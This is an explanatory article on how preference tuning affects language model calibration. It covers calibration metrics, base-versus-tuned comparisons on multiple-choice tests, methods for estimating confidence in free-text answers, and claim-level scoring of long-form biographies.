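# How preference tuning affects calibration in open-ended and long-form answers

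## What does calibration mean, and what did multiple-choice tests show?

A language model is a program that produces text by assigning probabilities to what might come next. Its calibration is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its average accuracy. Preference tuning is a stage of training that moves a model towards answers people prefer, and it is a large part of turning a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. On multiple-choice tests, chat models are usually more overconfident than the untuned models they came from. But most people ask chat models questions without listing options, and the answer may be a single name or a page-long biography. Multiple-choice results don't establish how well calibrated models are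 on such answers.

### From base model to chat model

A base model has only been pre-trained, which means that developers have adjusted it to give more probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, recall the standard result that this penalty is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. So pre-training pushes towards calibration, at least for single tokens.

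A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers teach it to answer by training it on example answers to instructions, still by next-token prediction. Many papers call this step instruction tuning, though some use "instruction-tuned" for a model that has also been through the later steps.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. As *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, developers gather people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. The most common algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO).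 A penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. It starts from a formula for the ideal result of RLHF, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

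Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r the reward, π_ref the model before preference tuning, β the strength of the penalty for drifting from π_ref, and Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving the formula for r expresses the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. Developers can therefore train directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against π_ref.

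A "tuned model" is a chat or instruct model that has been through SFT and usually preference tuning. The term doesn't specify the training recipe, which varies between models. For instance, training for the Qwen3 models ends with a reinforcement-learning step called GRPO, according to *Know When You're Wrong* (2026).

### Scoring calibration

Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

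where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the right answer and P̂ the model's confidence. No finite test can check this at every value of p. Researchers instead sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten of them, and compare average confidence with the share of correct answers inside each bin. A reliability diagram plots the two against each other. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a dramatic dip may concern a handful of questions.

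Expected calibration error (ECE) takes care of that by weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

with n answers in M bins, B_m being the answers in bin m. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which 45 are correct (75%), and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 22 are correct (55%). The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. Nearly all of it comes from the top bin.

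The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p̂ and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

The model in the example has a Brier score of about 0.24, and lower is better. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, explain why to report this score alongside ECE. A model can bring its ECE close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, but the Brier score reaches its minimum only when the probabilities match the true frequencies. ECE also changes with the choice of bins, which papers rarely justify.

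AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a correct answer, picked at random, has higher confidence than a wrong one picked at random, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\bigl(\hat{s}(x^+) > \hat{s}(x^-)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\bigl(\hat{s}(x^+) = \hat{s}(x^-)\bigr)$$

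where ŝ is the confidence, x⁺ a question the model got right and x⁻ one it got wrong. At 0.5 the confidence carries no information. The example model comes out at 0.61, which is not much better.

Accuracy, calibration and discrimination can change separately. Relabeling the confidences on the same 100 answers, from 95% to 75% and from 60% to 55%, lowers the ECE from 0.14 to zero. Accuracy stays at 67% and AUROC at 0.61, because the answers and their order haven't changed. Giving all 100 answers a confidence of 67% keeps the ECE at zero but lowers AUROC to 0.5, so the confidence no longer helps to spot errors. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) mentions the extreme case of a random guesser that puts 25% on each of four options and is perfectly calibrated at 25% accuracy. Accuracy can also improve while calibration gets worse. Guo and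 colleagues found this in image classifiers years before chat models, when a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old 5-layer one but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

ECE also depends on how hard the test is. If a model gives every answer 100% confidence, all its answers fall in one bin, and its ECE is one minus its accuracy. Its ECE is therefore 0.10 on a test where it gets 90% right and 0.60 on a test where it gets 40% right. No model with the same accuracy that errs only towards overconfidence can have a higher ECE, since confidence can't go above 100%.

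*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) includes one PPO-trained version of Llama 3 8B whose confidence was almost always close to 100%. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it got 90.4% right and had an ECE of 0.096. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that it had to answer directly, it got 10.5% right and had an ECE of 0.895. Both ECEs equal one minus the accuracy to within a thousandth, so they differ because the model's accuracy differed, not its confidence. Someone comparing only the ECEs would wrongly conclude that its confidence was reasonable in science and terrible in arithmetic.

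### What happens on multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice questions make a model's confidence easy to measure. Xiao and colleagues ask the model for a single letter, take the probabilities it assigns to the tokens A, B, C and D, and divide each by the sum of the four. The largest resulting probability is the confidence in the model's answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the finding widely known. It plotted GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy, before and after post-training, on part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The base model was "highly calibrated", and post-training significantly hurt its calibration. Post-training hardly changed accuracy on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, where the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had already reported, from a quick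 side experiment, that RLHF models looked very miscalibrated and that a single rescaling of their probabilities largely fixed this.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The best current evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, whose base versions anyone can download and test. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU. They tested each tuned model twice, once with the same plain prompt as its base model and once inside the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's messages from the assistant's in ordinary use. The table gives their results. Its last column is the ECE each tuned model would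 have if it were always 100% confident.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned (chat template) | ECE, base | ECE, tuned (plain prompt) | ECE, tuned (chat template) | One minus tuned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
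| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

ECE rises in every pair, by about 16 points on average. About 13 of those points appear with the plain prompt, so the chat template contributes little. The Brier score also gets worse in every pair, rising from an average of 0.153 to 0.232, even though the tuned models answer more questions correctly, which by itself would tend to improve the score.

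The last column changes how the table reads. Both tuned Gemma models sit at or next to the ceiling, which means that they give nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%. The 27B model has a much lower ECE than the 4B one, but mostly because it makes fewer mistakes. The two Llama models reach only about half of their ceilings, so some doubt survives in them. (This reading assumes that the scores cover the chosen letter only. The paper describes scoring all four options, but a fully certain Gemma 3 4B would then come out near 0.21, so the published 0.421 looks like a score for the chosen letter.)

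Xiao and colleagues measured ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20 in four other models tuned with RLHF or DPO, but they picked those models for their poor calibration, so the figures don't show how general the result is. They passed over the official Llama 3.1 8B partly because it looked decently calibrated in their tests. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.167 in the table, and it suggests that prompts and question sets matter a good deal. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, found that ECE fell after tuning for some pairs of model and task, such as Llama 3 8B on the humanities part of MMLU. But tuning worsened calibration in every combination they tried when they read confidence from the option letters and used a stricter error measure that counts the probabilities of all the options.

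It is less clear that preference tuning is responsible. The pairs in the table compare models before and after all of post-training, so they cannot separate the effect of SFT from that of later steps. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) did separate them, and found that instruction tuning caused most of the loss of calibration, while RLHF after it added little. That study used older models and its own training runs, so its results may not hold for current training recipes, but they are a good reason not to attribute all 16 points to preference tuning.

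### Why free answers might differ

None of these measurements involves a model writing an answer in its own words. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) reprints the GPT-4 plots and warns that they show calibration on a multiple-choice test, not in generated text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) also reprints them and notes that the only plausible responses were A, B, C and D.

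On a multiple-choice test, the model answers with one letter from a fixed list, and the probability it assigns to that letter is its confidence in that option. An open-ended answer can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the capital of France. A model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and the probability of a correct answer is spread over all of these wordings. A low probability for one exact string may therefore reflect only the choice of phrasing. Researchers have to estimate confidence another way, for example by sampling several answers or by asking the model how sure it is, and these methods can disagree.

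The lettered format may also be an unfair test of a chat model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note that tuned models tend to open with a word like "Certainly" or "Sure", and that their first-token probabilities match their accuracy poorly. The format could therefore account for some of the measured harm to calibration. Calibration could still be worse in free text, because blind guessing scores 25% on a four-option test and close to zero on an open question. Accuracy can therefore fall much lower on open questions, which raises the maximum possible ECE. However, a model writing freely can hedge or decline to answer, which it can't do when it must give a single letter.

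Calibration is harder to measure in long answers than in multiple-choice tests. A biography may contain dozens of claims, and it might get the birthplace right, the university wrong and the prize half right. The whole text therefore cannot be scored as 1 or 0, and a single confidence figure for it would not show readers which sentences to doubt.

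## How can confidence be measured when the answer is free text?

If a chat model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the answer is wrong, but scoring the model's calibration also requires a measure of how confident it was. On a multiple-choice test, that measure is the probability the model assigns to the letter of its answer. For free text, researchers have four substitutes. Token confidence combines the probabilities of the words the model wrote. P(true) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true. Stated confidence is the percentage the model gives when asked how confident it is. Sampling confidence is how often the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question many times.

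### Token confidence

The probability of a whole answer s to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its N tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Computing this takes only one answer, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which commercial services often don't provide. The product also shrinks with every added token, so a full sentence scores lower than a single word that means the same. A common correction takes the geometric mean, which is the product raised to the power 1/N, where N is the number of tokens. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that this correction has worked in practice but has little theory behind it. In their tests, correcting for length mattered a great deal on CoQA, a dataset of questions about a passage with both short and longer answers. It made no difference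 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions whose answers are usually a word or two.

Predictable filler words raise the average. If each word of the Sydney sentence is one token, and the five words before "Sydney" have a probability of 0.98 each and "Sydney" has 0.30, the product is 0.27 but the geometric mean is 0.80, even though only "Sydney" answers the question. Kuhn and colleagues point out that some tokens matter more to the meaning than others, but they don't measure how much filler inflates the average. This could easily distort a comparison of base and tuned models. A tuned model that restates the question before answering will get a higher average than a base model that replies with one word, even if both give "Sydney" the same probability.

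The product and the mean each score one exact string, so both depend on how the answer is worded. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* argues that because an answer can be paraphrased in many ways, we shouldn't expect calibrated probabilities when the model hasn't seen the answer options.

### P(true)

The same paper introduced P(true) to avoid the wording problem. The researcher samples an answer from the model, then gives the model a new prompt containing the question and the answer, labeled "Proposed Answer", and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(true) is the probability that the model assigns to (A). This requires one extra call and access to the probabilities of the option tokens.

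The paper's tests used base models with up to 52 billion parameters. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(true) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. On short-answer tasks, P(true) improved further when the model was shown five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. Models still tend to rate their own answers as plausible, including the wrong ones.

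Kuhn and colleagues found that P(true) was much worse than their own method at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, they used models of at most 30 billion parameters and ten solved examples instead of the original work's twenty, which may explain part of the gap.

P(true) also turns a free-text answer into a two-option question. If preference tuning distorts the probabilities of A, B, C and D on a multiple-choice test, it may distort those of "(A) True" and "(B) False" in the same way. A poor P(true) score in a tuned model is therefore weak evidence about how the model behaves when it writes freely.

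### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, had five commercial models report a line of the form "Confidence: X%". Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, asked for the probability in a separate call after the model had answered. Both approaches need only the model's text output, so they work with any chat model.

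But the percentage is itself generated text, so it need not match the model's probabilities for the answer, and it is often too high. Small choices in how the replies are processed also affect the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the percentages from 50 replies to each question, so their figure includes the confidence a model stated in answers it gave only once or twice. They also counted a reply with no readable percentage as 100%, which can only raise the average.

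### Sampling confidence

To get sampling confidence, a researcher puts the same question to the model many times, each time in a fresh context, and groups the answers by meaning. The largest group becomes the model's answer, and its share of the samples becomes the confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues call the grouping rule a collapsing function. It maps every string z that the model might write in reply to x to a class k, and the probability of a class is the total probability of all its wordings:

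$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z) = k} p(z \mid x)$$

where B is the collapsing function. Nobody can add up every possible string, so the shares in the sample serve as an estimate.

Suppose ten sampled answers to the Australia question contain six versions of "Canberra", three of "Sydney" and one of "Melbourne". The model's answer is Canberra, with a confidence of 0.6. Canberra is correct, so the question contributes the pair (0.6, 1) to the calibration score. If Sydney had come up six times, the pair would be (0.6, 0). ECE or the Brier score is then calculated from the pairs for many questions.

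Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question. When a model answered in full sentences, they had a second language model, Qwen3-14B, reduce each sentence to its core, so that "Seattle, Washington" became "Seattle" and "eight" became "8". For trivia questions, they then asked Qwen3-14B whether pairs of answers agreed. They could compare final answers to maths problems directly. The method doesn't need the tested model's probabilities, but it takes dozens of calls per question, plus the work of grouping matching answers.

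Sampling confidence depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities before each draw. At a temperature of zero, a model gives essentially the same answer every time, so its sampling confidence is close to 1 whatever the question. Nakkiran and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Kuhn and colleagues got the best separation of right and wrong answers at 0.5. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Question Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* found that fixed temperatures chosen by rule of thumb give systematically miscalibrated confidence, and that fitting a single temperature improves calibration. A comparison of base and tuned models should therefore report the temperature used for each.

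The method scores the model's most common answer, but a user normally sees a single reply. Suppose a model gives the right answer six times out of ten on every question and spreads its errors over many different wrong answers. Its single replies are right 60% of the time, which matches a confidence of 0.6. But its most common answer is always right, so the calibration score makes the model look underconfident by 40 percentage points. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this pattern in base models that reasoned step by step through school maths problems.

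Most importantly, π measures how much a model's samples agree, not whether they are correct. As Wang and colleagues point out, a model can have a confidence of 1 and be wrong in every sample. For example, a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time. Training that makes a model's answers more uniform will also raise its sampling confidence, even if its most common answer to every question stays the same and it is right no more often than before.

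### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced a related score, semantic entropy, which uses the whole spread of meanings where sampling confidence uses only the largest class:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

with c running over the classes. It is zero when every answer means the same and grows as the answers scatter. For the 6–3–1 split it comes to 0.90, using natural logarithms. A 6–4 split between two cities has the same sampling confidence, 0.6, but an entropy of only 0.67, because there is less scatter among the alternatives.

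Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the benefit of merging answers that have the same meaning with a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings but 0.33 over the two meanings. Their method groups two answers together if a small classifier finds that each implies the other in the context of the question. It then uses token probabilities to calculate the weight of each group, so it needs those as well as repeated samples.

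They tested the score on OPT, a family of base models, with ten samples per question. For the 30-billion-parameter version on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.80 for length-corrected entropy over strings. Simply counting the distinct meanings reached 0.79, so on these questions most of the useful information was already in that count. (On CoQA the count did much worse, at 0.66 against 0.77.)

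Results for semantic entropy measure discrimination rather than calibration, because an entropy of 0.90, for example, is not a probability and can't be checked against a percentage of correct answers. Kuhn and colleagues reported AUROC for this reason. They argued that the Brier score would require the probability of every possible wording of the right answer, which is intractable to compute for free text. Sampling confidence avoids this problem by estimating the probability of a meaning from counts.

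### The bias in the largest share

Estimating confidence from a few samples introduces a bias. Wang and colleagues study two ways to estimate the true probability of the model's most likely meaning, c* = max π(k). The usual same-sample estimate uses one set of answers to find both the most common meaning and its share of the answers. The held-out estimate uses one set to choose the answer and a separate set to measure how often that answer comes up.

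The same-sample estimate is too high on average. Suppose a model is equally likely to say Canberra or Sydney, so that c* is 0.5. In ten samples, the larger share is above 0.5 unless the answers tie five-five, which happens about a quarter of the time, and its average is 0.62. The more frequent answer probably owes some of its share to luck, an effect auction theorists call the winner's curse. A researcher who took 0.62 as the model's confidence would see overconfidence that comes purely from the small sample.

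In the same example, the held-out estimate averages exactly 0.5, because both cities have that probability whichever one the selection set favours. When one answer is more likely, the held-out estimate is on average too low for that answer's probability if the selection set sometimes picks the other. If Canberra has a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.4, ten selection samples will pick Sydney about 27% of the time (with ties settled by a coin flip). The held-out estimate then averages 0.55 and the same-sample estimate 0.65. The held-out estimate is still unbiased for the answer that the selection set chose, which is also the answer that gets graded.

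Both estimates approach c* as the number of samples n grows. The observed shares settle down to the true probabilities, so luck adds less to the top share, and the selection set almost always picks the answer that really is most likely. Wang and colleagues show that, up to constants, the bias of either estimate is no larger than the smaller of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 2K}{2n}} \quad \text{and} \quad (K-1)\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\Delta^2}{2p}\right)$$

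where K is the number of classes, Δ the gap between the two most likely ones and p their combined probability. When one answer leads clearly, the exponential term makes the bias vanish quickly. In a close race it shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many samples. In the fifty-fifty example, the same-sample estimate still averages 0.56 with 50 samples.

In practice, the choice makes little difference. Across the 15 combinations of commercial model and test that Wang and colleagues ran, the held-out ECE was always lower, but by at most 0.02. A lower ECE isn't necessarily a better estimate, because anything that reduces an overconfident model's confidence also reduces its ECE. According to their analysis, the held-out ECE is closer to the true value when the top two answers are almost tied, but can be further from it when the gap is a little wider.

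### Errors in grouping and grading

The grouping step can also introduce errors. Kuhn and colleagues checked their classifier against 300 hand-labeled examples per dataset and found it was right 93% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsense, accuracy on CoQA fell to 61%. If the classifier splits the six Canberra answers into groups of four and two, confidence drops from 0.6 to 0.4. If it wrongly merges Sydney with Canberra, confidence rises to 0.9. These errors may affect base and tuned models differently, because one may vary its wording more than the other.

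All four kinds of confidence also depend on a grader that decides which answers are correct. Feng and colleagues measured how often common graders get this wrong. They drew 998 short answers from an existing dataset and had people check 400 of them against the facts. The table shows some of their results. For a grader that only labels answers right or wrong, the figures are roughly the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of correct answers it rejects.

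| Grader | Average score given to wrong answers | Average score lost by correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference answer | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Reference answer appears in the reply | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| BEM, a model trained to spot equivalent answers | 0.395 | 0.153 |
| Language model judge, right or wrong | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| Language model judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 |
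| FactForm, their own judge, which also looks up facts | 0.073 | 0.082 |

Exact match is nearly useless because it rejects any reply that adds a word to the reference. This can especially distort comparisons between a base model that answers in one word and a chat model that writes a sentence. The language model judges do far better but still reject many correct answers, mostly because their lists of reference answers are incomplete or out of date. Feng and colleagues balanced their sample using the dataset's own verdicts, so the rates may differ on an ordinary test.

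Other checks of language model judges are more favorable. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) reports that its judge matched rule-based grading in 99.3% of runs on questions with whole-number answers. The judge agreed with a human on 98% of factual questions with a single answer in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), and on 92.8% of the items in factual lists in *ListQA* (2026). *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that its judge was about 92% accurate on short answers. However, the human graders in *Why Don't You Know?* and *ListQA* followed the same rules as the judge. Such a check shows whether the judge applies the rules as a person would, but it can miss gaps in the reference answers. Feng and colleagues' annotators looked up the facts themselves, and by their estimate about 30% of the sampled answers that the dataset had marked wrong were right.

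Strict grading makes models look overconfident. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at 80% confidence, and the right-or-wrong judge grades its answers with the error rates in the table. Measured accuracy would be about 65%, so grading errors alone would make the model look overconfident by about 15 points.

Grading errors can also change which kind of confidence looks best. Take two confidence measures, a and b, for the same n answers. If s is the grade an answer received and Y the grade it deserved, Feng and colleagues show that the errors shift the difference between the two Brier scores (a minus b) by

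$$-\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_{a,i} - p_{b,i})(s_i - Y_i)$$

Each time the grader rejects a correct answer, the comparison shifts toward whichever confidence measure scored that answer lower. A pilot with 141 answers compared raw stated percentages with adjusted versions that the researchers had selected using exact match. The adjusted versions' Brier scores were better by 0.239 under exact-match grading but worse by 0.103 under human grading. In a repeat on new questions, they were again worse under human grading, but only by 0.017, which could have been chance.

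Two studies can both report how preference tuning affects "calibration" while measuring different things, so a claim that tuning harms calibration is incomplete unless it specifies the source of the confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues warn that some earlier findings on preference tuning use a different notion of confidence from theirs and are not directly comparable. The choice of measure can make a large difference. For GPT-5.4 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Wang and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.52 with stated confidence and 0.18 with held-out sampling confidence.

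## How is a long answer with many claims scored?

The measures for short answers treat a reply as either right or wrong, but a biography is usually partly right. Suppose a user asks a model about Mara Lindqvist, an invented chemist, and it replies, "Mara Lindqvist was a Swedish chemist, born in Uppsala in 1931. She studied at Lund University and won the Norblad Prize." An encyclopedia article confirms most of this, but gives her birth year as 1929 and doesn't mention the prize. Sampling confidence is also hard to apply, because if the model writes ten more biographies of Lindqvist, hardly any two will have the same meaning throughout.

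Researchers usually score the individual claims instead of the whole text. They split the answer into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and check each one against a source. They then assign each claim a confidence and compare confidence with correctness across all the claims. In this table, the confidence comes from ten new biographies generated by the same model.

| Claim | Does the source support it? | Fresh biographies that support / contradict / don't mention it | Share of all ten that support it | Share that support it, ignoring those that don't mention it |
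|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was Swedish | Yes | 10 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| She was a chemist | Yes | 10 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| She was born in Uppsala | Yes | 6 / 2 / 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| She was born in 1931 | No (it gives 1929) | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| She studied at Lund | Yes | 4 / 1 / 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| She won the Norblad Prize | No (no mention of it) | 1 / 0 / 9 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

If each claim's confidence is the share of all ten biographies that agree with it, average confidence is 60%. The source supports four of the six claims, or 67%. The Brier score is 0.13 and the AUROC is 0.88. The ECE with ten bins is 0.27, but that figure means little because most of the bins in use hold a single claim. In real tests, researchers pool the claims from hundreds of answers.

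### Splitting and checking

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern that later methods follow. They asked models for biographies, split each one into short statements with one piece of information each, and counted the share that Wikipedia supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where A_y is the list of claims in the answer y and C is the source. A model's FActScore is the average of f over all the biographies it doesn't decline to write. Whole sentences would be too coarse a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The method assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that all claims matter equally. A wrong birth year therefore costs as much as a wrong profession.

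Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a language model judges each claim with the help of retrieved Wikipedia passages. For each of the three models they tested, the best variant came within two percentage points of the human score. This result is less reassuring for calibration than for the overall percentage. A wrongly accepted claim cancels out a wrongly rejected one in the percentage, but such errors don't cancel in the same way in a calibration score, which pairs each verdict with that claim's own confidence. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately, yet a smaller model combined with a second test often came closer to the human score because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections offset each other.

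LongFact and its checker SAFE (the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues released in 2024, extend the approach beyond biographies. LongFact is a set of prompts on 38 topics. *FactAlign* (2024) says that each prompt also asks for as many details and examples as possible. SAFE uses a language model to extract the claims, make each one self-contained (for example, by replacing "she" with "Mara Lindqvist"), and drop the irrelevant ones. It then checks the rest with Google Search instead of Wikipedia.

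Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object in *VERISCORE* that FActScore and SAFE extract everything, even though much of what chat models write can't be checked, such as a comparison of a plant pigment to a superhero's cape. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning those that describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It also gives the extracting model the neighboring sentences, so the model can resolve pronouns without a separate rewriting step. Annotators who compared the claim lists preferred VeriScore's to SAFE's 93% of the time. VeriScore checks each claim against up to ten Google results.

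SAFE and VeriScore also take into account how much a model gets right. For an answer with N claims, of which S are supported,

$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

where K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for coverage (the score is zero if S is zero). With K set to 8, the Lindqvist biography has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.57. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims extracted from the answers of all the models they compared. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims, which is usually lower and so easier to reach. A model's score therefore depends partly on which other models are in the test, and scores from different papers aren't directly comparable.

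FActScore and F1@K measure accuracy and coverage, not calibration. A calibration study needs only the verdicts on the claims, plus a confidence for each.

### A confidence for each claim

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compares five ways to get that confidence. The simplest takes a set K of fresh answers to the same prompt (20 in its experiments) and asks another language model whether each one supports the claim. The confidence is the share that do:

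$$\text{Conf}(c) = \frac{|K_s|}{|K|}$$

where K_s is the set of supporting samples. A variant also identifies the set K_c of samples that contradict the claim, and ignores those that don't mention it:

$$\text{Conf}(c) = \frac{|K_s|}{|K_s| + |K_c|}$$

The last two columns of the Lindqvist table show these two scores.

The other three methods ask the model about its own claim. For P(true), the prompt may contain only the claim, which keeps other claims from influencing the judgment. It may also include the topic or the original passage, which helps when a claim is hard to understand on its own. For a self-rating, the model gives a number from 0 to 10.

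Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence in each claim from its token probabilities. For some of the models it compares, *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) matches each extracted claim to the words it came from and combines the probabilities of those tokens. These probabilities are conditional on everything the model has already written, so if the first paragraph mistakenly places Lindqvist in Uppsala, a later mention of Uppsala may get a very high probability.

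The two sampling scores differ only in how they treat samples that omit a claim. Nine of the ten fresh biographies leave out the Norblad Prize. The model may have no stable information about a prize and have made one up once, or the prize may be real but too minor for most short biographies. Counting omissions as doubt gives the prize a confidence of 0.10, which would be too low if the prize is real. Ignoring omissions gives it 1.00, based on a single sample. In the example, ignoring omissions raises average confidence from 60% to 84%, so a model that looked slightly underconfident now looks overconfident, and the Brier score worsens from 0.13 to 0.23.

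*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* suggests that samples often omit a claim because they cover different topics. General remarks, such as that a person had a big impact on their field, recur in many samples, while the specific details in the middle of a biography vary between samples. The support share therefore partly measures how central a fact is. As with short answers, tuning that makes a model's biographies more uniform would raise this score even if the facts were no more reliable.

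Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared three ways to treat samples that neither support nor contradict a claim. They used a classifier to estimate the probability p_e that a sample implies the claim and the probability p_c that the two conflict. They then averaged one of three scores over ten samples: p_e, which counts silence as doubt; p_e/(p_e + p_c), which ignores silence; or 1 − p_c, which counts it as agreement. In all ten combinations of five models and two datasets, p_e was best at telling right claims from wrong ones. So a claim that the model rarely repeats is, on average, more likely to be wrong. But this doesn't make p_e a probability that the claim is right, and most of the claim-level scores they tried had an ECE above 0.1.

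Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask questions about each claim rather than regenerate sentences of the biography, because a new sentence might be about family where the old one was about work. A language model turns each claim into questions that the claim would answer, such as "Where was Mara Lindqvist born?" The original model answers each question three times. The researchers compute the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim, and average it over the questions for that claim. They tested this on 150 hand-labeled claims from 21 biographies by GPT-4, where it separated true from false claims better than P(true) or asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. As with short answers, the method can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

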